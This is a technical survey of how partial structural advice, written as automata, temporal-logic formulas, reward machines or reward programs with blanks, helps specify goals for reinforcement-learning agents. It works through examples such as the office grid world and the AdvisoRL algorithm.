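# Partial structural advice to learning agents and the specification of their goals

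## What structural advice is and what a specified goal is

Structural advice is partial information that a person or another model gives an agent about the shape of a task or its solution. It may be an order of steps, a condition that must hold along the way, or a program with some lines left blank. People give such advice when they know something about how a task should go but cannot write down the whole goal, which is probably the normal case. Neider, Gaglione and colleagues (2021), in *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment*, call it overly optimistic to assume that an engineer knows the goal completely and overly pessimistic to assume that the engineer knows nothing about it.

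A goal is specified when someone has defined success precisely enough for a computer to act on it. Structural advice does not define success that precisely, and how much it helps depends on what the agent's software does with it.

### The office world

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. In a small example from Neider and colleagues, the program (the *agent*) moves about an office floor, a grid of cells, some of which are marked with letters from a to g. Its *state* is the cell it stands in. Its *actions* are moves in the four compass directions, and it sometimes slips. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in every state. After each move the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over an *episode*, one run from the starting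 cell to the end. Later rewards count for less, because a reward at step i is multiplied by γ^i, where the discount factor γ is just below 1.

The agent's task is to visit b, then d, then c. It gets a reward of 100 for completing that order, −50 for reaching c too early and −10 for every visit to g. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that artificial agents have no inherent perception of reward, so someone must program it, and an error in that program is an error in the goal.

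Cell c gives a reward of 100 on one visit and −50 on another because the reward depends on the agent's history. A policy based only on the current cell cannot account for that history, so the agent needs a record of the events that affect the reward.

A *label* is a named high-level event that the agent can detect, such as "standing on b" in this example. A person usually writes the labelling function, which attaches labels to the agent's moves. A *trace* is the sequence of labels from one episode, along with the rewards where they matter. If we leave out the blank cells, an agent that passes b, g, d and c in that order produces the labels b, g, d, c and the rewards 0, −10, 0, 100.

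A *reward machine* turns the first of those sequences into the second. It is a finite automaton, a device with finitely many internal states, that reads one label at a time, outputs a reward and moves to its next state. For the office it needs three working states and a final one, q3:

| Machine state | Progress so far | On b | On d | On c | On g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | none | 0, go to q1 | 0 | −50 | −10 |
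| q1 | b | 0 | 0, go to q2 | −50 | −10 |
| q2 | b, then d | 0 | 0 | 100, go to q3 | −10 |

The agent now chooses its moves based on both its grid cell and the machine's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that, when the two are combined, the reward again depends only on the present, so standard learning algorithms apply. Their own office has coffee, mail and breakable decorations, and researchers still test on it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), for example, includes detailed results for three office maps and five reward machines.

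### Part of the task, in two notations

Suppose now that the person remembers only that b matters. This can be written as a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence of labels and accepts or rejects it. Neider and colleagues give a two-state example. It moves from q0 to q1 at the first b, stays there whatever follows, and accepts if it ends in q1.

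They take the DFA to mean that a sequence can earn a positive reward only if the DFA accepts it, though acceptance doesn't guarantee one. The advice is *compatible* with a reward machine if the DFA accepts every trace that ends in a positive reward. In the office, the only positive reward is the 100, which arrives only after b, d and c, so every trace that ends with it contains b. The advice "b must occur" is therefore compatible with the task, but "a must occur" is not, because the sequence b, d, c earns 100 without a.

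The two-state automaton leaves most of the task unspecified: the roles of d and c, the order, the penalty at g and all the numbers. Neider and colleagues consider the lack of numbers an advantage because people find it easier to rule out behaviour than to supply exact values.

A second notation, *linear temporal logic* (LTL), is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces it to work by Pnueli in 1977. LTL adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", ◯ for "next" and U for "until". The partial advice becomes ◇b, "eventually b". The full order becomes ◇(b ∧ ◯◇(d ∧ ◯◇c)), "eventually b, and after that eventually d, and after that eventually c". The formula ¬c U b means that the agent must stay off c until it has been to b.

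Computer scientists first used LTL for systems that run forever, but episodes end. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) studied LTL over finite traces and found it less expressive than finite automata. Every formula translates into an automaton that accepts exactly the sequences satisfying it, and ◇b translates into the two-state machine above. However, some automata have no equivalent formula. For example, a two-state DFA can check that the agent visits b an even number of times, which no LTL formula over finite traces can express.

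### Specification, constraint and advice

A formula does not determine its own use. Take □¬g, "never step on g".

When a rule against crossing g is part of a *specification*, it helps define success, so an episode that crosses g has failed even if it ended well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems with a specification in this strict sense, a mathematical description of which effects on the world are acceptable. A separate component, the verifier, would check the system against it.

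As a *constraint*, the formula forbids the step. The usual way to enforce it is with a shield, a program that monitors the agent's proposed actions and replaces any that would break the rule. According to *Follow the STARs* (2025), a shield should intervene if and only if the run would otherwise violate the formula. Shields work with any learning algorithm, but *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) acknowledges that someone must supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

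The formula is a recommendation when it is given as *advice*. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) allow in *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that advice may describe a poor way of doing things, may not apply everywhere and may contain errors. They contrast advice with constraints, which can eliminate the best policy.

Suppose that γ is 0.99, and that the quickest route through b, d and c takes 20 steps and crosses g at step 10, while the route that avoids g takes 40. The short route is worth about 81.8 − 9.0 = 72.8 and the long one about 66.9, so under the reward as written, the agent should cross g. A shield for □¬g would force the detour. An agent that treats □¬g as advice may try the detour first and still settle on the short route. The shield is a mistake if the person meant the −10 as a penalty that a shorter route could outweigh. If they meant to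 prohibit crossing g, the mistake is in the reward.

People can also give wrong advice without noticing. In one experiment in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), giving a learner the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made learning significantly worse in a simple environment with no threats.

### From the advice taker to advice-taking learners

The idea of advising a program is nearly as old as the field. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the *advice taker*, a program that would solve problems by drawing conclusions from sentences in a formal language. A teacher would improve its behaviour by telling it about its surroundings and what the teacher wanted, while knowing little or nothing about its inner workings. McCarthy thought that for a program to be able to learn something, it must first be possible to tell the program that thing.

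McCarthy also observed that people instruct computers mainly in imperative sentences, and one another mainly in declarative ones, with a few imperatives to state what they want. Imperatives are faster to carry out and assume no previous knowledge. The order of declaratives matters less, so afterthoughts are easy to add. Structural advice uses both styles, since an LTL formula is declarative and a step-by-step plan is a list of imperatives. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky described the advice taker and the new programming language for symbolic expressions, later called Lisp, in which they meant to build it.

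A working system took about two decades to appear. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, credit the first one to Hayes-Roth and colleagues, who in 1981 wrote concepts, rules and heuristics for a card-playing agent as Lisp expressions. Hayes-Roth's group also divided advice-taking into five steps: receive the advice, convert it into an internal representation, make it usable, integrate it with what the agent already has, and judge its value. The third step is harder than it sounds, because advice such as "avoid g" has no effect on the agent's behaviour until some procedure works out which moves lead towards g.

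*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes a reinforcement learning agent that takes advice from a human observer. The agent was a neural network that estimated how much reward each action would eventually bring. The observer watched it learn and occasionally made suggestions, written as short programs in a simple imperative language. Maclin and Shavlik inserted these programs directly into the network, where further learning refined them. Good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward at whatever stage of training the observer gave it, and later advice could add to the gains. The advice changed the agent's estimates but not its reward, so experience could overrule it.

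Researchers have since used the word "advice" more broadly. Najar and Chetouani found it applied to rules, preferences, explanations, feedback and even demonstrations. They define it as any teaching signal that a teacher can communicate without performing the task. They also distinguish general advice, which a teacher can give in full before learning starts, from contextual advice, which makes sense only at a particular moment. Structural advice is mostly general.

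### When advice makes a goal more specifiable

Faster learning is the benefit that researchers usually measure. Whether the goal itself has become clearer is a separate matter, and it needs its own test. Let H be the set of goals that fit the evidence so far, and H_A the subset that also fits the advice A. The advice makes the goal *more specifiable* if three conditions hold:

1. H_A is strictly smaller than H.
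2. The goal that the person intends is in H_A.
3. A person can verify both of these facts.

To apply the test to the office, suppose we know only that the 100 goes to an agent that visits three different lettered cells in a fixed order. With seven letters, there are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 candidate goals. The advice "b must occur" leaves 90 of them, "b, and later d" leaves 15, and the full order leaves one. The wrong advice "a must occur" also leaves 90, but the intended goal is not among them, so the count alone does not distinguish good advice from bad.

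Real candidate sets are far larger, but researchers can sometimes count them. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes a robot that carries items from a pickup point to a drop-off point on a four-by-four grid while avoiding a danger zone. The program was given sequences of grid cells and the action probabilities of an expert policy, but not the rewards or the labels. With histories of up to three cells, more than 150,000 combinations of machine structure and labelling fitted the data. With histories of up to nine, 12 remained, and these should count as one goal because they differed only in the names of their parts.

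In that experiment, observed behaviour narrowed the set of candidate machines. The method can also use one optional piece of structural knowledge, that repeating an event does not advance the task, as a further condition on the candidates. Structural advice in general can work the same way, with a person's statement ruling out machines that the data have not yet excluded.

Verification is the hardest condition to meet. The two-state automaton clearly excludes sequences without b, but whether b belongs in the goal depends on what the person intends, which they may not have worked out. Even a correct automaton yields the wrong goal if the labels are wrong, for example if the detector for b fires in the corridor outside the room. Shehab and colleagues describe writing reward machines by hand as laborious and prone to errors that can lead to unintended behaviour.

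### Three questions and five routes

Anyone who gives an agent structural advice needs to answer three questions. The first is *goal fidelity*, or how closely the goal the agent acts on matches the goal the person had in mind. The second is *auditability*, or how reliably a person can tell what the agent will do or has done from the advice, the learned object or the record of behaviour. The third is whether the system discards wrong advice, works around it or builds it into the goal.

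The answers depend largely on how the advice enters the system, and there are five main routes:

- It can define the goal, as when a person hands the agent a complete reward machine and every reward comes from that machine.
- It can be a correctable guess about the goal, as in Neider and colleagues' algorithm AdvisoRL, which considers only reward machines compatible with the advice and drops the advice when a trace contradicts it.
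- It can guide exploration, so that the agent tries the suggested behaviour first while the reward still decides which policy is best.
- It can limit the solutions, as a shield does for actions and as a program sketch, a program with blanks for a solver to fill, does for code.
- It can be text in a language model's prompt, such as a plan or a context file (a standing file of instructions for a coding agent), which the model may or may not follow.

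By the test above, advice that only guides exploration does not make a goal more specifiable. It can greatly reduce the training needed, but it leaves the set of candidate goals unchanged.

Even the effect on behaviour is uncertain when the advice is text in a prompt. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), one model wrote advice for another, which followed most of it exactly or in part and ignored some. Following advice can also lower an agent's score. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), the researchers used notes on earlier failures to draw up 50 general directives, in five families, for a shopping task. When they tried the families one at a time, only one raised the score. Others lowered it, for instance by telling the agent to give up on a product whose exact option was missing.

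## Automata and reward programs that define the goal

When a person gives an agent a complete reward machine, that machine is the agent's only source of information about what the person wants, and more training only makes the agent better at pursuing whatever the machine rewards. The person therefore has to get the machine's structure, reward values, and input labels right.

### What a state-based reward cannot express

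A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a reward of this kind. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks such a reward can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, by choosing a reward function. This setup separates the question of what the task is from the question of whether any reward conveys it.

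Alice can define her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). A ranking carries more information than a single best policy. In a grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start, and Alice probably cares about the difference.

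For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues proved that some examples have no Markov reward. In one of their examples there are two states, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each. To make this concrete, suppose the agent passes through room 1 and then room 2, and each room has a red and a blue button. The task is to press a different colour in each room. Let the reward be a for red and b for blue in room 1, and c for red and d for blue in room 2:

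| Buttons pressed | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| red, then blue | yes | a + γd |
| blue, then red | yes | b + γc |
| red, then red | no | a + γc |
| blue, then blue | no | b + γd |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), as do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, whatever numbers Alice picks, the acceptable policies cannot both have higher totals than both unacceptable ones.

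A reward machine solves the problem by systematically adding state, which here means a little memory. It moves to one state if the agent presses red in room 1 and to another if the agent presses blue, and in room 2 it outputs 1 only if the agent presses the other colour. Both acceptable sequences then earn γ, and the other two earn nothing. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the impossibility holds for rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space, and that adding state in a simple way can resolve a counterexample.

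Memory does not help with every task. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither ever reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so a reward machine cannot reward them differently either. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy, because a player who always picks one of several equally good actions does just as well. Adding the machine's state to the agent's does not change this.

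Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that take a task and a finite environment and either construct a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists. A designer who can write down the whole environment can therefore check whether the task needs a machine.

### How the notations compare

Reward machines and LTL are two of many formalisms for specifying a goal. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 such formalisms in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They say one formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They chose rankings because training often stops short of the best policy, so an objective is more useful if it also ranks imperfect policies correctly.

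Subramani and colleagues found no formalism that is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise. Reward machines and LTL can each express a task that the other cannot. The most expressive formalisms in the comparison can express everything that those ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these top formalisms is tractable in general. The results cover only policies that depend on just the current state, which is a significant restriction for questions about memory.

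An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so an LTL objective ranks policies by how likely they are to make the formula true. A reward machine adds up numbers, so in the office it can weigh the −10 for crossing g against the time that a detour takes. LTL has the advantage for runs that never end, where it can require an agent to return to a place infinitely often.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis, ranks reward machines below LTL for this reason. It treats them as equivalent to regular expressions, which cannot describe infinite sequences. The ranking considers only which sequences count as success, not the numerical rewards. For episodes that end, De Giacomo and Vardi's result favours automata instead. The thesis also argues for LTL as the more concise and intuitive notation, although people can misread both formulas and machines.

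### Goals without a deadline

LTL's greater expressiveness makes learning harder. The standard guarantee in this field is that an agent is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), which means that after a certain number of steps it will, with high probability, have a policy close to the best one. The number of steps can depend on the size of the environment and the error the designer will tolerate, but not on unknown transition probabilities.

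In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that an LTL formula has such a guarantee if and only if it has a finite horizon. This means that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula is true, as with "b within 50 steps". The formula ◇b, "eventually b", has no such limit.

In a simplified example of the difficulty, an agent must choose one of two corridors and wait there. In the first, a door to b opens with probability p at each step. The second has no door. With unlimited time, waiting in the first corridor reaches b with certainty, however small p is, and waiting in the second never does. Yet if p is one in a million, an agent that waits 100,000 steps in the first corridor still has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing happen. For any number of steps fixed in advance, p can be so small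 that the agent will probably never see the door open in that time. Yang, Littman and Carbin constructed two families of environments to prove the result for every infinite-horizon formula, and their experiments with existing algorithms supported it.

Researchers have looked for rewards that approximate such formulas. Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, cite a 2022 result by Alur and colleagues to note that LTL can generally be translated into a reinforcement learning objective only with some loss of optimality. They use a proxy from earlier work. Their example is a farming robot that must keep visiting the first and third of three fields without ever entering the second. An automaton built from the formula accepts a run that returns to a particular automaton state infinitely often. The robot gets a reward of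 1 at each return, and the discount applies only at those moments, so taking longer over a round does not reduce the robot's total reward.

The proxy can rank policies differently from the formula. Suppose that under policy A the robot completes each round with probability 0.99 and otherwise strays into the second field, which ends its rewards. It is certain to stray eventually, so A satisfies the formula with probability 0. Under policy B the robot fails at the outset with probability 0.6 and otherwise continues correctly forever. With γ at 0.99, A has value 49.7 and B has value 40, so the agent prefers the policy that is certain to break the rule. With γ at 0.999, A has value about 90 and B has value 400, so the agent correctly prefers B. The designer would need to know how rarely the robot strays to know in advance how close to 1 the discount must be.

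A deadline restores the guarantee but alters the goal. A run that reaches b at step 51 fails "reach b within 50 steps", and an agent told to "stay out of the second field for 10,000 steps" may enter it at step 10,001. Discounting ordinary rewards has a similar effect, because a reward far enough in the future is worth almost nothing. This change to the goal seems acceptable for most practical tasks, provided that the designer chooses the deadline deliberately rather than keeping a default.

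### Reward programs with blanks

A designer may know which events matter but not how much to reward each one. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2021) let the designer write the reward as a program with the numerical values left blank. A learning algorithm then finds values that explain how an expert behaves when demonstrating the task.

Their simplest task, DoorKey, takes place on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal cell, and it sees at most a seven-by-seven area in front of it. The environment's own reward arrives only at the goal. The designer's sketch has five holes:

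| Hole | Event | When the program uses it |
|---|---|---|
| ?1 | reaching the goal | always |
| ?2 | unlocking the door | always |
| ?3 | closing the door | until the total penalty would exceed the reward for unlocking |
| ?4 | picking up the key | before the agent has unlocked the door |
| ?5 | dropping the key | before the agent has unlocked the door |

Poorly chosen rewards in this program could lead an agent to pick up and drop the key repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. If picking up the key gave a reward of 0.5 and dropping it gave -0.2, the agent would gain 0.3 each time it did both, or 30 over a hundred repetitions, while reaching the goal might give only 1. The designer therefore adds *symbolic constraints*, which are inequalities between the holes. One requires ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0, so that picking up and dropping the key never gives a net gain. Others make the reward for the goal at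 least as large as that for any other event, and the reward for unlocking the door at least as large as that for any event except the goal.

Many sets of numbers satisfy these inequalities, and the demonstrations have to decide among them. The algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and produces a batch of trajectories.
2. The program, filled in with the currently most likely numbers, scores those trajectories, and the agent trains on the scores.
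3. A neural network called the sampler proposes several other sets of numbers, and each resulting program scores the same trajectories.
4. A second network learns to tell the expert's trajectories from the agent's.
5. The sampler shifts towards numbers whose preferred trajectories the second network mistakes for the expert's. It incurs a penalty if its most likely numbers violate the constraints.

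At the end, the algorithm returns the most likely program and the trained agent.

The designer thus supplies the relevant events, the way they interact and the inequalities, while the expert supplies evidence about magnitudes. If the designer forgets an event, no number of demonstrations can add it to the goal, because the program has no hole for it. Zhou and Li acknowledge that a sketch may have no completion that reproduces the expert's behaviour, in which case their algorithm looks for the nearest fit.

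With ten demonstrations of DoorKey, agents reached high performance after fewer interactions than agents trained on the environment's own reward. Performance stayed close to zero with two established methods that learn from demonstrations without a sketch. Agents reached an average return of 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, just as quickly with one demonstration as with ten. One demonstration was also enough in KeyCorridor, where the agent searches several rooms for a key. In ObstructedMaze, which adds locked rooms, hidden keys and balls that block the way, six demonstrations worked about as well as ten, but performance fell drastically with fewer. The learned programs also transferred to larger versions of the tasks, in one case from two rooms to nine.

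Zhou and Li then tested how much the demonstrations mattered by choosing numbers at random, subject only to the constraints. They tried three sets of numbers per task:

- In a larger DoorKey grid, the random numbers beat the environment's own reward but did worse than the learned numbers.
- In KeyCorridor, agents with random numbers needed more interactions than agents with no reward program at all.
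- In ObstructedMaze, they kept pace early on, and then their performance tended to decline.

Removing the constraints while keeping the demonstrations also hurt performance. In DoorKey, the agent then did about as well as one trained on the environment's own reward. The constraints and demonstrations therefore complement each other, and a designer who has ruled out the obvious loopholes still cannot assume that any remaining reward values will work.

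In all these tests, Zhou and Li scored the agents by the environment's own reward, which gave them an independent measure of success. Someone writing a reward program for a task without such a measure would have to recognise a bad set of numbers from the agent's behaviour.

### Machines written by foundation models

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, to do the designer's job. One model takes a description in ordinary language and a picture of the environment, and writes the reward machine, along with Python code that detects the labels and a short instruction for each machine state. A second model criticises the draft, and the first revises it over several rounds. A person can replace the second model in any round.

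The agent trains on the sum of the machine's rewards and the environment's, so the environment's reward also helps define the goal. But that reward comes only at the end of the task, so the agent learns only from the machine until it first reaches the end. On three hard grid tasks, agents with these machines earned nearly perfect rewards, while none of the comparison methods made any progress. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. These results are averages over three runs.

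Creus Castanver and colleagues also list what people had to fix:

| Environment | Problem with the machine | What a person did |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | none found after three rounds | checked it |
| UnlockPickup | it ignored the possibility of dropping the key | asked for a transition back to the earlier state |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | none reported | nothing |
| KeyCorridor | its rewards were too sparse | suggested rewarding progress such as entering new rooms |
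| Craftium (the Minecraft-like world) | none reported | nothing |
| MetaWorld (robot arm tasks) | its reward values led agents into a local minimum | rescaled the values |
| XLand-MiniGrid (1,000 machines) | none reported by a person | nothing |

The UnlockPickup mistake was in the structure of the goal. Without the extra transition, the machine would stay in its "has the key" state after the agent dropped the key, and the agent would receive the wrong instruction from then on.

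The KeyCorridor machine may have described the goal correctly and still have been a poor guide. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), which covers machines learned from the agent's experience, gives an example of the difference. Pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent can see only the room it is in. Three machines define the same goal, since each gives 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise, but they differ in how much they help the agent. The simplest has no useful memory, while the most detailed one records whether a cookie is available and, once the agent has enough evidence, which room the cookie is in.

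In MetaWorld, the rewards were attached to the right events but had the wrong values. Robot arms learned, for example, to grasp an object and then not move it to its destination. A person corrected this by scaling the rewards for particular events.

Creus Castanver and colleagues give conditions under which a machine's extra rewards should leave the best policy for the original task unchanged. No cycle of machine states may have a positive total reward, and the final reward must exceed anything the agent could collect without finishing. In UnlockPickup, gaining the key adds 0.1 and losing it subtracts 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that drops the key one step after picking it up still keeps 0.001, so the final reward must be large enough to make finishing the better choice. More importantly, the conditions concern the best possible policy, and a learning agent can stall well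 short of it, as the robot arms did.

The XLand row shows that the process can run without people at the scale of 1,000 machines, but not that people would have found nothing to change. No person changed any of the machines, and another language model judged whether they were correct. By that model's scores, larger models produced correct machines and code much more reliably than smaller ones, so some of the output was faulty. Mistral-Small was better at writing a valid machine than at writing the code to detect its labels.

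A reward that works at one stage of training can also be wrong for another. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, argue that rewards written by language models are hypotheses that need testing. They copy a partly trained agent, train each copy briefly on a different candidate reward and compare the copies on a common measure of success. The comparisons were unreliable while the agent was weak.

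Wu and colleagues trained agents on a simulated cabinet task for a robot arm. When agents trained from the start on the reward that matched the task most faithfully, success peaked at 0.215 on average and fell to 0.022 by the end. When they began with a reward that gave more frequent feedback and switched to the faithful one after a short warm-up, success peaked at 0.389 and ended at 0.163. Results varied widely across the eight runs in each condition. The procedure requires a measure of success separate from the candidate rewards, and a person doesn't have one when the machine is the only definition of the goal.

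### When the labels are wrong

Even a correct reward machine depends on its label detectors. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) studied unreliable detectors in the office world, which contains coffee, mail and decorations. In its Coffee task, the agent must reach a coffee machine and then the office without stepping on a decoration.

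Suppose the coffee detector is 99% accurate, whether or not coffee is present. The office has 108 cells, two of them with coffee. If the agent visited every cell once, we would expect 1.98 correct detections from the two coffee cells and 1.06 false ones from the other 106. So when the detector fires, the probability that coffee is present is 1.98 / 3.04, or about 0.65. An ordinary reward machine would move to its "has coffee" state each time the detector fires, and it would be wrong about a third of those times.

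Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for every machine state instead of committing to one. After each step it considers every combination of an old machine state and a possible set of labels. It multiplies the probability of the old state by the probability of the labels and adds the result to whichever state the machine would enter next:

new belief in u′ = Σ (old belief in u) × (probability of labels L), summed over every u and L that lead to u′.

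In the example, the agent starts out almost certain that it has no coffee. After one detection, the belief is 0.3486 for "no coffee yet", 0.6513 for "has coffee" and 0.0001 for "task complete". The agent chooses its actions using all of these probabilities and its position. Its reward is also an expectation, equal to the rise in the probability that it has succeeded minus the rise in the probability that it has failed irrecoverably. Extra rewards for probable progress speed up learning.

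The update treats each reading as independent, which causes an error when the agent stays in place. If the agent keeps walking into a wall beside the coffee machine and gets the same reading, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Since the reward depends on the belief, the agent could in principle gain reward by repeating a reading. Parac and colleagues saw little practical effect in their experiments.

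Prob-IRM also learns the machine itself from noisy traces. Parac and colleagues compared it with a correct handcrafted machine that used the same belief update, and with ISA, an older learning method that treats every detection as correct. They set the detectors so that a detection was correct with probability 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. This is an easier test than the example above, because these probabilities already account for how rare each event is. In the main experiments, only the detector for the first required event was noisy, except in the task with both coffee and mail, where two detectors were noisy.

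In the Coffee task and the task with coffee and mail, Prob-IRM matched the handcrafted machine at all three levels, though it took longer because it had to find a machine first. When the agent had to visit four places in order, Prob-IRM succeeded at 1.0 and 0.9 but did worse at 0.8, mainly because of one difficult set of maps. ISA solved all three tasks with perfect detectors but did worse with noisy ones, especially on the four-place task. In a second environment, where the agent touches moving coloured balls in a set order, Prob-IRM solved every task at every noise level.

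The handcrafted machine did not always perform better. When Parac and colleagues made all three relevant detectors noisy in the Coffee task, the learned machine did better than the handcrafted one, which was correct. The correct machine has a direct transition from the start to "task complete" for when coffee and the office occur together. With both detectors noisy, each step adds a small probability to that transition, and the episode ends once the total probability of having finished reaches one half. The learned machine accumulated that probability more slowly, so fewer episodes ended by mistake. Inspecting the correct machine would not have revealed this problem, because it arose only when the machine was combined with those detectors.

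Detection errors reduce performance more on longer tasks. With detections correct 80% of the time, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, slightly worse at four and drastically worse at five. If each place needs one correct detection and errors are independent, the chance that every detection is correct is 0.8³, or 51%, for three places and 0.8⁵, or 33%, for five. Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated noise with detectors trained on data from 1,000 random episodes. The detector for decorations was the weakest, with an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. With these detectors, both the learned and the handcrafted machine led to suboptimal policies, and the learned one did only slightly worse than the handcrafted one.

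Prob-IRM assumes that the agent learns with certainty, for instance from a human supervisor, when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Prob-IRM uses this information, which a reward machine alone does not provide, to decide when to replace the agent's current machine. Even if every episode is judged correctly, the learned machine may not capture the intended goal. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Every successful trace then includes coffee, so the simplest reward machine that fits the traces requires only reaching the office. The agent would succeed every time in that building but might arrive without coffee in one with a second entrance.

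## Partial automata as correctable guesses about the reward

When a reward machine is the only definition of the goal, the agent has nothing to check it against. In many tasks, though, the environment supplies a reward, such as the score in a game, and the person giving advice doesn't know the full rule behind it. A partial automaton can then serve as a guess about that rule, and the agent can drop the guess when a reward contradicts it. Neider and colleagues' AdvisoRL algorithm treats advice this way.

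### How AdvisoRL learns

AdvisoRL extends JIRP, an algorithm that learns a reward machine and a policy at the same time, without advice. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) tested JIRP on a simulated car that had to cross a residential area. At intersections, the car had to stop for exactly one time step if it was on an ordinary road and keep going if it was on a priority road. It received a reward of 1 for arriving without breaking these rules, and 0 otherwise. JIRP found optimal policies within 100,000 training steps, while two comparison methods still received almost no reward after as many as two million.

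AdvisoRL adds the person's automata to this process:

1. The person supplies one or more advice DFAs, such as the two-state automaton for "b must occur".
2. The algorithm starts with a reward machine that is compatible with all of them. This machine is the *hypothesis*.
3. The agent runs an episode, using the hypothesis as its memory of what has happened so far.
4. The algorithm compares the rewards the agent received with the rewards the hypothesis outputs for the same labels. If they differ, it stores the trace as a *counterexample*.
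5. It deletes every DFA that rejects a sequence which earned a positive reward.
6. If the stored traces or the DFAs have changed, it builds a new hypothesis. This is the smallest machine that reproduces every stored trace and is compatible with every remaining DFA.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for as long as training lasts.

In step 3 the agent uses Q-learning, a standard method. For each machine state v it keeps a table q_v(s, a), which estimates the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in cell s. After a move to cell s′ that earns reward r and takes the machine to state v′, it updates the table:

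q_v(s, a) ← (1 − α) q_v(s, a) + α (r + γ max q_v′(s′, a′)),

where α sets the speed of learning and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. Here r is the reward the agent actually received. The same move also updates the tables for all the other machine states, using the rewards that the hypothesis would output in those states. One step onto c can therefore teach the agent both that c costs 50 too early and that it pays 100 after b and d, as long as the hypothesis is right about both.

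The DFAs never choose an action or add to the reward. They affect the agent only by restricting which hypotheses the algorithm may build.

Step 5 deletes a whole DFA even if only part of it is wrong. Suppose a person advises "b, then d, then a, then c" in the office, where the agent doesn't need to visit a. The first success without a removes the entire automaton, including the correct parts. If the person had supplied "b must occur", "d must occur" and "a must occur" as separate automata, only the last would be deleted, but the separate automata wouldn't specify the order.

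### The search for the smallest machine

A machine with enough states could memorise every stored trace and predict nothing about new ones, so AdvisoRL looks for the smallest machine that fits. Xu and colleagues note that deciding whether a machine with at most k states fits a set of traces is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Neider and colleagues use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. They write a formula that has a solution exactly when a suitable machine with n states exists. Starting at n = 1, they increase n until the solver finds a solution, which describes the machine.

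The formula combines three groups of constraints:

- In every state, each label leads to exactly one next state and one reward. The reward must be a value that appears in the stored traces.
- When the machine reads the labels of a stored trace, it must output the rewards of that trace.
- The machine may not output a positive reward for a sequence that an advice DFA rejects.

The last group has to cover sequences that the agent has never met. The formula therefore runs the machine and the DFA side by side. Let y(p, p′) be true if some sequence of labels takes the machine to state p and the DFA to state p′. Let o(p, l, r) be true if the machine outputs reward r when it reads label l in state p. Then for every machine state p, and for every DFA state p′ and label l that take the DFA to a non-accepting state, the formula requires

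y(p, p′) → ¬ ⋁ o(p, l, r), where the disjunction ⋁ covers every positive r.

In words, if the machine can be in state p while the DFA is in state p′, and label l would then leave the DFA in a rejecting state, the machine must not give a positive reward for l in state p.

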